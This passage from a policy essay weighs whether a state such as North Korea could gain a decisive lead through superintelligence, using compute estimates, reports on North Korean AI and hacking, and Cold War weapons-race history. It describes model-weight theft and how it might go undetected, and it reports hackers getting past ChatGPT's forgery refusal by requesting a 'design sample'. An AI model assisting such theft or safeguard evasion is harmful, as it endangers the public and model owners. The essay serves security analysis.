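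Competitors also catch up without stealing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of research, put the best open-weight models about three months behind the leading closed ones in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026. Its newest figure, from October 2026, is six to seven months, but that covers only cyber capabilities, so the overall gap may not have grown. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute had found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

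The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, compared with tests that keep their questions private. If Epoch AI's overall index had the same bias, the actual lag would be seven or eight months instead of four.

A lag of four to eight months would make lasting dominance difficult at today's pace. But that figure comes from a period of fairly open development. A government that believed it was close to a decisive strategic advantage would probably end that openness, and the lag could then grow when it mattered most.

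### Whether a few months could be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that gradual progress does not rule out domination. He disputes the view that, because innovations spread through trade and theft, there will always be other projects only slightly behind, and coalitions will form against the leader. He later admitted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

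He uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. A four-month lead would then equal three to thirty-three years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Thirty-three years is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner credits to the winners of the 1991 Gulf War. A four-month lead could therefore be minor or overwhelming, depending on the speed of the takeoff, which nobody can yet predict.

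A state whose AI did thirty-three years of research in four months would still have to manufacture the weapons it had designed. The coalition in the Gulf War, by contrast, had already built its aircraft and trained its pilots, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Until its new weapons were built, the state could use only advances that run on existing machines, such as cyberattacks, propaganda, better military planning and better software for the drones it already owned. A lead of a few months is therefore more likely to be decisive if software alone can disarm a rival than if the leader needs factories.

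If an intelligence explosion made research six times faster, a stolen model would fall behind by six months of progress at today's pace for every month the thief failed to improve it. But the stolen model could also automate the thief's research, so a thief with enough compute could start a similar explosion.

### A superintelligence in Pyongyang

Suppose North Korea is given a superintelligence that obeys it, though such obedience is far from certain. The country has a nuclear arsenal but few chips and little modern industry.

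North Korea's superintelligence would be as clever as anyone's, but the country would have too few chips to run many copies. To use invented numbers, if each copy needed a hundred chips, a country with a thousand chips could run ten copies, while a company with a million could run ten thousand. The shortage might not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, although superintelligent models might not shrink as quickly.

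Cyberattacks would probably come first, because North Korea already has skilled hackers and would need little new equipment. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A superintelligence could presumably break into much better-protected systems. North Korea could use it to steal money, blackmail officials and take over computers abroad to run more copies of it.

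A small, poor state could also ask a superintelligence to design a biological weapon, as Aschenbrenner fears. Fearon notes that producing and delivering such weapons on a large scale is a separate problem from knowing how to make them, but a highly infectious pathogen would avoid much of that work because it would spread by itself. This may be the most dangerous thing such a state could do with a superintelligence.

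Even with superintelligence, North Korea could not quickly become a great industrial power. A perfect design for a chip factory does not provide the machines, pure chemicals and electricity that the factory needs. Robots could not yet do the construction work, since they still struggle in unstructured environments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The government could order its people to follow the AI's instructions, and might do this better than a democracy, but they would still be working with the country's existing tools. North Korea also could not occupy South Korea, let alone the United States, without an army able to survive the attempt.

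The ability to destroy a country does not necessarily bring the ability to rule it. North Korea can already kill enormous numbers of people in Seoul, but this has not given it control of South Korea. Threats of destruction deter invaders well but are less effective at forcing others to surrender, because carrying them out would bring retaliation that ended the regime. A new pathogen would give North Korea another way to make the same threat, and it might also infect North Koreans. If the AI could also design a vaccine, the regime could protect its population from the disease but would still be vulnerable to American nuclear weapons.

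With enough time, a superintelligence might make money for North Korea through companies abroad, win over foreign officials and gradually buy the industry the country lacks. But if North Korea had copied the model from someone else, the original builder would probably still have it too. The builder would also have many more chips, and could use its copies to look for North Korea's hackers, agents and front companies. North Korea would have years to become powerful only if nobody else had a comparable system, which is unlikely for a state with so few chips.

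The realistic danger in this case is mass death or ruinous blackmail, which would be terrible enough without lasting North Korean rule.

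## What North Korea could build, steal or borrow

To get superintelligence first, North Korea would have to train it or steal it from whoever was about to finish it. It has not publicly shown a model close to the leading ones. Its government announces far more than outsiders can check, so official claims should be kept separate from what researchers have found in its scientific papers, its television footage and the traces its hackers leave.

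### The chatbot and the computers behind it

A computing exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026 included "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", a chatbot that answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. Kim Il Sung University developed it with a local software company. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a state television report of 17 November, which the think tank 38 North analysed. According to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), 38 North thought the chatbot was more likely to run on an open-weight model from an American or Chinese laboratory, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than on a model North Korea built entirely by itself.

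North Korea, however, presents the model as its own. A banner at the exhibition announced the development of "our style" generative AI. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* explains that the country commonly uses this phrase for things it has made itself. But 38 North took the on-screen warning against political questions as a hint that the model could answer them. Either a general-purpose foreign model or a home-made one trained on foreign text could do that, so the warning does not show where the model came from.

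Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists several ways North Korea may have made the chatbot. It may have trained its own model, adapted an open-weight model with its own data, built a system that looks up answers in approved documents, or simply given an existing model special instructions. Only the first would show that it can train a large language model from scratch. Nobody outside the country has tested the chatbot, so its quality is unknown too.

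머니투데이's *정신 노동까지 대신한다"…북한 최고 엘리트가 개발한 AI 봤더니* (2026) reports a talk by Choi Hyun-kyu, who studies North Korean science at a South Korean research institute. Choi rejected the common view that the North lacks the electricity, data centres and specialists to develop AI. He pointed to its strength in mathematics and to a program for the board game Go that North Koreans wrote in the 1990s and that won several world competitions. But he called the country a "resource-constrained fast follower" that adapts foreign open-source models and does not yet have the means to build the largest ones, and he said its performance claims need checking.

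The best evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from AI papers that its scientists published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) read these papers. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that they mention Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server card; its GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card; and a Qualcomm smartphone chip, all released between 2016 and 2018. American export controls forbid their sale to North Korea, so the institute suspects that they arrived second-hand or through third countries.

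The scientists used this equipment for face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video. HRF, a human rights group, warns that the regime could use such tools to watch its own citizens. Kim Min-jung, who wrote the INSS report, concluded only that North Korea has laboratory servers and consumer cards, and said the papers do not show that it has built large-scale AI infrastructure.

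The papers set only a lower limit on the quality of North Korea's chips, because a military laboratory with better ones would have good reason to keep them out of a journal. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 AI publications from North Korea between 2017 and 2023, against about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States, but it leaves out North Korea's domestic journals. A large project would be harder to hide than a few good chips, since it would need a great deal of electricity and cooling. 38 North writes that the country has no large data centres.

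### Drones, missiles and hackers

Since 2024, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has repeatedly ordered his engineers to develop AI-enabled drones. In October 2026 the government showed off small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles, according to the political scientist Kim Sang-bae. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, boasted of missiles that use AI and fly low to evade interception.

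Film of a drone hitting its target does not show whether software or a person steered it. In *Not just nukes*, Seo (2025) asked Bruce Bennett of RAND about an earlier test, held in September 2025. Bennett thought it quite possible that the steering was a mixture of both, and he doubted that North Korea could obtain enough electronics under sanctions to build many such drones. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean member of parliament, thought the drones probably carried rudimentary AI that learns the shapes of targets.

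Some evidence from outside the state media suggests that North Korea is working on this. At a conference in Russia in June 2026, researchers from its Kim Chaek University of Technology presented a method for spotting small objects in aerial images, according to Albeu's *Koreja e Veriut nxjerr chatbotin e parë me AI*. But software that recognises a tank can run on a phone chip, so even if every claim about the drones is true, that is little evidence that North Korea could train a leading language model.

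The evidence about its hackers is stronger, because foreign companies can see what they do. In 2025 a suspected North Korean group used ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military identity card, according to *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025). Seo explains that the hackers got around the ban on forgeries by asking for a "design sample", then sent the picture in an email containing hidden malware. Google had already found North Korean hackers using its Gemini chatbot to seek information on the South Korean military and to steal cryptocurrency, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*.

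By late 2026 North Korean hackers were routinely using AI. VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* describes an October report by Microsoft on a group it calls Jade Sleet, which uses AI to research targets, write malicious code and fix errors. Another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than a hundred documents in August and September, each tailored to trick a particular target. It made dozens of them within a few minutes, so Microsoft concluded that AI had very probably written them.

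American and Japanese investigators blame the group Jade Sleet for the Binance theft, according to HeadTopics' *바이낸스 해킹 주범 북한, AI 해킹 기술 '정착' 단계 진입*. Harrison Dupré writes that the hackers probably used AI, but how much it contributed is unclear. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that software had moved the stolen money automatically, but could not tell whether a person or an AI had chosen the first destinations. A pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan rejects the accusation against North Korea and complains that the FBI has not explained how it linked the accounts to the country. VOA reports that the INSS has found no confirmed case of AI running a North Korean operation by itself from break-in to theft.

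Some hackers may also be running models of their own. In an interview for 김's *북한 해커, AI와 결합해 더 정교해져*, Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX says that a North Korean group called Kimsuky has built AI models into its malicious software and its own computers. He adds that North Koreans who work for foreign AI organisations under false names take what they learn home. The reports do not show that Kimsuky trained these models from scratch, and downloading them would be much easier.

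### Training a leading model alone

By a rough calculation, North Korea would need about 2,600 years to train a leading model on the hardware in its papers. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The calculation assumes that North Korea has a thousand P100s, each capable of at most about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second at the low precision used in AI training. It also assumes that they average 30 per cent of that speed, because cards spend much of their time waiting for data.

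**1,000 × 2 × 10¹³ × 0.3 = 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second**

**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,600 years**

North Korea would need nearly ten million P100s to finish in a hundred days. At 250 watts each, they would draw about 2.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

This assumes that training methods don't improve, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold every year, starting a year later could cut the job to about 880 years on the same thousand cards, and starting two years later could cut it to about 290. Starting a little over seven years later could cut it to one year. If the compute needed falls sixfold every year, the wait for a one-year job is between four and five years.

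| Number of P100s | Wait if compute needed falls 3-fold a year | 4-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 years | 7.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 7.2 years | 5.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 10,000 | 5.1 years | 4.0 years | 3.1 years |

The fourfold column matches the estimate in Sytsma's study that better software doubles what developers get from their compute every six months. The result depends more on this rate than on anything else in the calculation, and the rate is very uncertain. Researchers estimate it mainly from models that well-equipped companies trained on modern chips. Some of the improvements may not work on a P100, and companies keep others secret, so North Korea's wait could be longer than the table shows.

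The other inputs are also uncertain, but they matter less. The figure of a thousand cards is invented, and the papers show only that North Korea has some, but a tenfold error would change the wait by only one or two years. An average of 30 per cent is probably generous, because a P100 has at most 16 gigabytes of memory, so a very large model would have to be spread over hundreds of cards that constantly exchange results. If they managed only 10 per cent, the wait would grow by up to a year. The figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate, but an error of a factor of two would change the wait by about half a year.

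With a thousand cards, North Korea would therefore match Grok 4, a model from July 2025, sometime between 2031 and 2034. By then the leading companies would have the same improved methods and far more chips. If their largest training runs only doubled each year, they would be more than a hundred times as large after seven years. Grok 4 is also not a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute one would take.

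North Korea is so far behind that it has almost no chance of building superintelligence first on its own. But the same arithmetic implies that chip shortages may delay its access to a given AI capability, including a dangerous one, by less than a decade, even if it gets no outside help.

### Downloading or stealing a model

North Korea can shorten that delay by downloading an open-weight model, which would put it only months behind the frontier. Even its old cards could probably run a large one. A model made of a trillion numbers takes up 500 gigabytes if each number is compressed to half a byte, which makes the model slightly less accurate. About forty P100s could hold it, with some memory left for computation. They would run it slowly, but a thousand cards could run two dozen copies.

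Downloading a public model cannot put North Korea ahead, because everyone else can download the same one. North Korean engineers could adapt the model to write malicious software or ignore its safety rules, but improving it greatly would take compute they don't have. The download would be almost impossible to detect, since a North Korean working in another country could get the model over an ordinary internet connection and carry it home on a disk. It might come to light later if a North Korean system gave the same odd answers as a known model.

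Theft is the only one of these routes that could give North Korea the world's most advanced model, even if its owner had not yet released it. North Korean hackers have broken into well-funded companies, and some North Korean workers already have jobs inside foreign firms. But there is no publicly known case of North Korea stealing a leading AI company's model weights.

Stealing weights can also take longer than stealing cryptocurrency. A thief who can approve a payment can move billions of dollars in minutes. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. A company could limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, and raise an alarm when someone tries to send more. But if the thief gets past these defences, the owner may never find out, because it still has its own copy of the weights, whereas Binance could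 see that its money had gone.

If North Korea stole a finished superintelligence, it would only be the second to have one. To be first, it would have to steal a nearly finished system and complete it before the owner did, even though the owner would have more chips and the people who designed the system. North Korea might still finish first if the owner paused for safety tests and North Korea skipped them. This is a valid argument against pausing while security is weak, but better security would address the risk more directly than rushing would.

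### Buying, smuggling and renting chips

North Korea might also use stolen money to buy better chips. Nvidia's H100 does about fifty times as much computation as a P100, so about 53,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in a year. They would draw about 75 megawatts, including cooling.

OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on ten gigawatts of data centres under their Stargate project, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would pay for about 3 per cent of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the $6 billion stolen from Binance for about 12 per cent. But a 75-megawatt computer able to repeat the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 would cost only about $3.75 billion, so on paper the Binance theft alone could pay for it.

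North Korea would get much less for the money in practice. It has to launder stolen cryptocurrency before it can spend it, and the newspaper that carried Kim Sang-bae's column reports that the United States has moved to seize $1.2 billion linked to the Binance theft. Smugglers also charge more for chips than Nvidia does. The regime has other uses for the money, too. Seo cites a United Nations estimate, made before the Binance theft, that North Korean hackers had stolen about $3 billion since 2017, much of which went to nuclear weapons and missiles.

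The number of chips is a bigger obstacle than their price. At eight chips to a server, smugglers would need to move more than 6,000 servers, each weighing over a hundred kilograms, as well as the equipment that connects them. 羅 describes an earlier INSS report suggesting that North Korea gets its American chips through a supply network centred on China, with shipping and finance in Southeast Asia. This network has delivered old cards to university laboratories, but nobody has shown that it could deliver modern servers by the thousand. North Korea would also have to repair the servers and power them, and Albeu notes that its electricity supply is unreliable.

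A few hundred smuggled chips could stay hidden in an ordinary building, but tens of thousands would probably be discovered. Investigators might notice front companies placing large orders, or servers that never reached their declared destination. Satellites might then detect new power lines, large cooling units and waste heat.

North Korea could instead keep the chips abroad, or rent them. Renting 53,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost a little over $900 million for a year, less than the Bybit theft brought in. But few companies could supply that many, and they would want to know who such a large customer was. The host country's government could also switch the chips off.

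Small rentals are much easier to hide, and so are subscriptions to commercial models. Such models already help North Korean hackers and IT workers, but the provider keeps the weights and can close the account once it recognises the customer. A false name and a foreign bank account may delay that for months. If a provider sold access to a superintelligence, a few hours of undetected use might be enough to do great harm.

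### Help from Russia or China

An ally could spare North Korea much of this trouble. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said in July 2025 that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, though he called sanctions a significant obstacle. The United Nations Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in 2016, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia*.

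Russia can teach North Korea mathematics and share what it has learned about drones in its war against Ukraine, but it is less able to supply chips. RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* quotes Pak Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, who points out that Russia itself depends on imported chips.

China has more to offer. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 45 foreign universities and research institutes whose staff had written papers with North Koreans. Several Chinese universities near the border were especially active. These papers show contact between scientists, but they don't show that the Chinese government wants North Korea to have a leading model.

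Joint papers and student exchanges leave public records, and a large shipment of chips might be detected in the ways described above. A secret gift of model weights could leave no trace. But China is short of chips, so giving them away would slow its own companies. It would also be giving a very powerful tool to a government it does not control. If China handed over a superintelligence, North Korea would not be the first to have it, because China would have had it already.

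### What the nuclear precedent shows

North Korea has already built nuclear weapons, which many people thought were beyond it. It did so while very poor, and after a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

North Korea built the bomb slowly and with a good deal of help. In the 1960s the Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and trained North Korean scientists. North Korea then built a larger reactor there that closely resembled a British type whose design was public. It started up in 1986 and produced plutonium, one of the two usual materials for a bomb. In the 1990s the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuges for making the other, highly enriched uranium.

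In 1994, after the United States considered striking the Yongbyon reactor, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and first tested one in October 2006 (Mielnik, 2026, *To nie Claude, a Kim. Korea Północna ma własny ChatGPT*).

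That explosion was weak, with the force of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, but the programme kept growing. 아시아투데이's *‘탄두 150발’ 실전용 핵무력… 한반도 안보 ‘核수렁’ 떠미는 北* (2026) cites a South Korean defence institute's estimate that North Korea had 127 to 150 warheads in 2025 and will have 201 to 243 by 2030. Some other estimates put the arsenal closer to fifty.

This history is a good reason not to assume poverty and sanctions will keep North Korea away from advanced AI for ever. It got the bomb by using a public design, accepting help from an ally and buying equipment from smugglers, and it might get AI in similar ways. It also kept going for decades when a normal government might have decided that the sacrifice was too great.

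North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, came 61 years after the first American one, and seven other countries had tested nuclear weapons before it. By then its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. The first country to build a superintelligence would have no such example to copy, and would need the best researchers and the most compute. North Korea has shown that it can persist and copy, which is what a country needs to catch up, but it has never been the first to develop a technology this important.

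AI would probably spread much faster than nuclear weapons did. A country with a complete set of plans for a bomb still needs years to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, but a copied model is ready to use. North Korea could therefore have a superintelligence a few years after the first one is built, or a few days after if the first builder guarded it badly.

Being late may also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city centre today, so North Korea did not need to match American weapons to deter an attack. If it used an AI system several years out of date to break into computers, it would face defenders with much newer systems, so it would gain less from the old system than from an old bomb. North Korea could still do terrible harm with an old system if it could design a pathogen for which nobody had prepared a vaccine.

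Someone who fears that North Korea will catch up should want a long gap between the first superintelligence and the first North Korean one. Securing model weights and tracing chips would lengthen that gap, but building the first superintelligence sooner would not, and it would probably give North Korea one to copy sooner.

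## Earlier weapons races: misjudged rivals and accidents of haste

A government that hurries to beat a rival relies on its own estimate of *a*, the chance in the earlier formula that the adversary comes first. Governments made several such estimates about weapons in the twentieth century, and historians can now compare them with what the rivals were doing. Some of the hurried programmes also had serious accidents, and inquiries found out much about the causes.

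### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret. In August 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. The letter brought little money at first. A 1941 British study concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and this did more to persuade Washington.

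In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German physicists knew as much as the Americans did and that their government was acting on it. He was roughly right about the physicists. But that same month German leaders decided not to attempt a bomb, because it would take several years and use materials and workers they needed elsewhere. They kept only a modest research project on reactors.

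By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat this as final while some reports remained unexplained. In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Further searches confirmed this by the spring of 1945.

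The programme did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan, which had no bomb either. Groves's caution is understandable, because a search can never prove that nothing is hidden. But a government that won't stop racing until it is certain its rival is not in the race may not get that certainty until it has defeated the rival.

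One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. *Rotblat Account* explains that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that his work lost its purpose when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He already had doubts. In March 1944 he had heard Groves remark over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, its intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the chief still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

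Rotblat later asked colleagues who, like him, had joined because of Germany why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. None of these reasons concerned Germany, so news about Germany could not change them. Rotblat recorded these answers some forty years later, and memory may have simplified them.

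Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, argued in 2022 that Szilard and his colleagues helped to speed up a dangerous technology because of a mistake. He accepts that their fear was reasonable in 1939. But he argues that the bomb may have arrived as much as a decade early, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify a project that took 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. He suggests that the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953.

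This is speculative. Britain also wanted a bomb, and the Soviet Union had begun a small programme during the war. But Soviet leaders began it partly because their spies had told them about the Western work, so some of the competition that would have made the bomb inevitable was a response to that work.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned in November that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Politicians called the danger the missile gap.

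Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, spent the summer of 1958 studying this danger at RAND. He worked seventy-hour weeks, reading secret reports. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. *Striking Second First*, a review of his memoir in *Inference*, recounts that by 1961 he was working with the Pentagon on plans for nuclear war.

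In 1958 he had read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Official estimates for 1961 fell steadily as that year approached.

| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1958, as Ellsberg recalled it | Several hundred |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

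Ellsberg remembered the true number of Soviet ICBMs as four, all at one site in northern Russia. The official estimates ranged a little higher because they allowed for launchers the Americans had not found. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

The analysts had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles because they had little evidence of how many existed and relied instead on how many Soviet factories could build. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that he was turning out missiles like sausages. But his first ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, so he built only a few and waited for a better one. American satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960, eventually showed how few there were.

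The agencies had also disagreed. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Rendall and colleagues point to other cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force may have sincerely believed its figures. But the people who knew most about the Soviet Union often had budgets that depended on their estimates, and secrecy made it hard for anyone else to check them.

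John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 warning of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In October 1961 his administration announced that the United States was well ahead, but the American programme kept growing, and by 1967 the country had more than a thousand ICBMs.

Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. He also thinks the October announcement, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a congress of his own party, may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. One of Khrushchev's reasons for sending medium-range missiles to Cuba was that they could reach American cities from there, which made up for his shortage of long-range ones. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had therefore helped to put the United States ahead, and the Soviet response nearly caused a nuclear war.

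Ellsberg concluded from the four missiles that the Soviet Union was not the second Nazi Germany he and his colleagues had imagined. He reasoned that a government bent on conquest would have built hundreds while it had the chance. The small number doesn't prove his conclusion, because a government with aggressive plans might also have decided not to waste money on a bad missile.

### Rivals who were faster, or who cheated

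American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for it and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion within days, but a CIA paper of 20 September still repeated the old forecast. President Truman announced the test three days later.

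The analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find, and they did not know how much its spies had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. So even without stolen plans, the Soviets would probably have had a bomb before the date the CIA thought most likely.

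This news did change American policy. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. This time the rival was in the race, because Soviet physicists had already started on a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. People who favour racing can fairly cite Sakharov, because he knew the Soviet programme from the inside and had no wish to defend the arms race.

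The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even better example for people who fear that a hostile state will build superintelligence first. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but developed weapons. At its height, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

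In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but had little idea how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end, though outsiders have never inspected some of the military laboratories.

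The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it for almost twenty years, partly because it misjudged its rival. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, but Nixon had shut down the US programme. Like the Manhattan Project, the Soviet programme was racing an opponent that had already dropped out.

The cheating did not let the Soviet Union dominate anyone, because a secret stock of anthrax did not protect it from American nuclear weapons. Whether cheating on an AI agreement would have as little effect depends on whether a secret lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

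### Two accidents of haste

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. It chose to cool them with air, which was quicker and cheaper than using water. Fans blew the air through the hot core and out of a tall chimney. In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too. It wanted to test one before an international agreement could ban testing, and it hoped that success would persuade the Americans to share their nuclear secrets again. The Soviet Union had already tested such weapons by the time Britain was ready, so the British were hurrying to meet a diplomatic deadline rather than to finish first.

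The new bomb needed tritium, a form of hydrogen. To produce it, the Windscale staff loaded one reactor with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns fiercely. Later cartridges held more of the alloy with less protection around it.

Another risk came from the graphite in the core. Radiation knocks graphite's carbon atoms out of place, which stores energy that can escape suddenly as heat. The operators had to warm the core from time to time to release this energy in a controlled way. They lengthened the interval between releases, so more energy built up before each one. The core's temperature sensors were in the right places for normal running but not for these releases.

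On 8 October 1957 the operators at Windscale thought a release of stored energy in the reactor was dying out, and heated the core a second time. Two days later they found it was on fire. They tried to push the burning fuel out with poles, then used water, although they knew it might cause an explosion. The fire went out on 12 October. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, and a study fifty years later estimated that the radiation had caused around 240 cases of cancer. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys, which other engineers had mocked as an expensive folly. The filters caught a good deal of the radioactivity, and the accident could have been much worse without them.

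An official inquiry under William Penney, who led the design of Britain's bombs, reported within three weeks. It blamed the second heating, which had come too soon and too quickly, but also criticised the instruments and the organisation of the work. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret, partly because he feared it would put the Americans off, and the public did not see it until 1988. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the accident, emphasised the pressure that the weapons programme put on a small, overworked staff. Neither reactor ran again, but Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb on 8 November, less than a month after the fire.

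The operators had released the stored energy eight times before, with some surprises but no disaster, and this probably made the ninth attempt look safer than it was. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which compares AI companies with the organisations behind three technological disasters, argues that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure. It attributes this drift to the way organisations work rather than to negligence or malice. Windscale partly fits this account, because the staff were following an established procedure that had become less safe as the demand for bomb material grew.

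The Nedelin disaster of 24 October 1960 was a simpler case of haste. The Soviet Union was preparing to launch the R-16, a new ICBM that would replace the clumsy missile Khrushchev had boasted about. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. The day before the planned launch, engineers found a fuel leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the rocket and return it for repair, which would have taken weeks. Nedelin and the other officials in charge decided to repair it on the launch pad with its tanks full.

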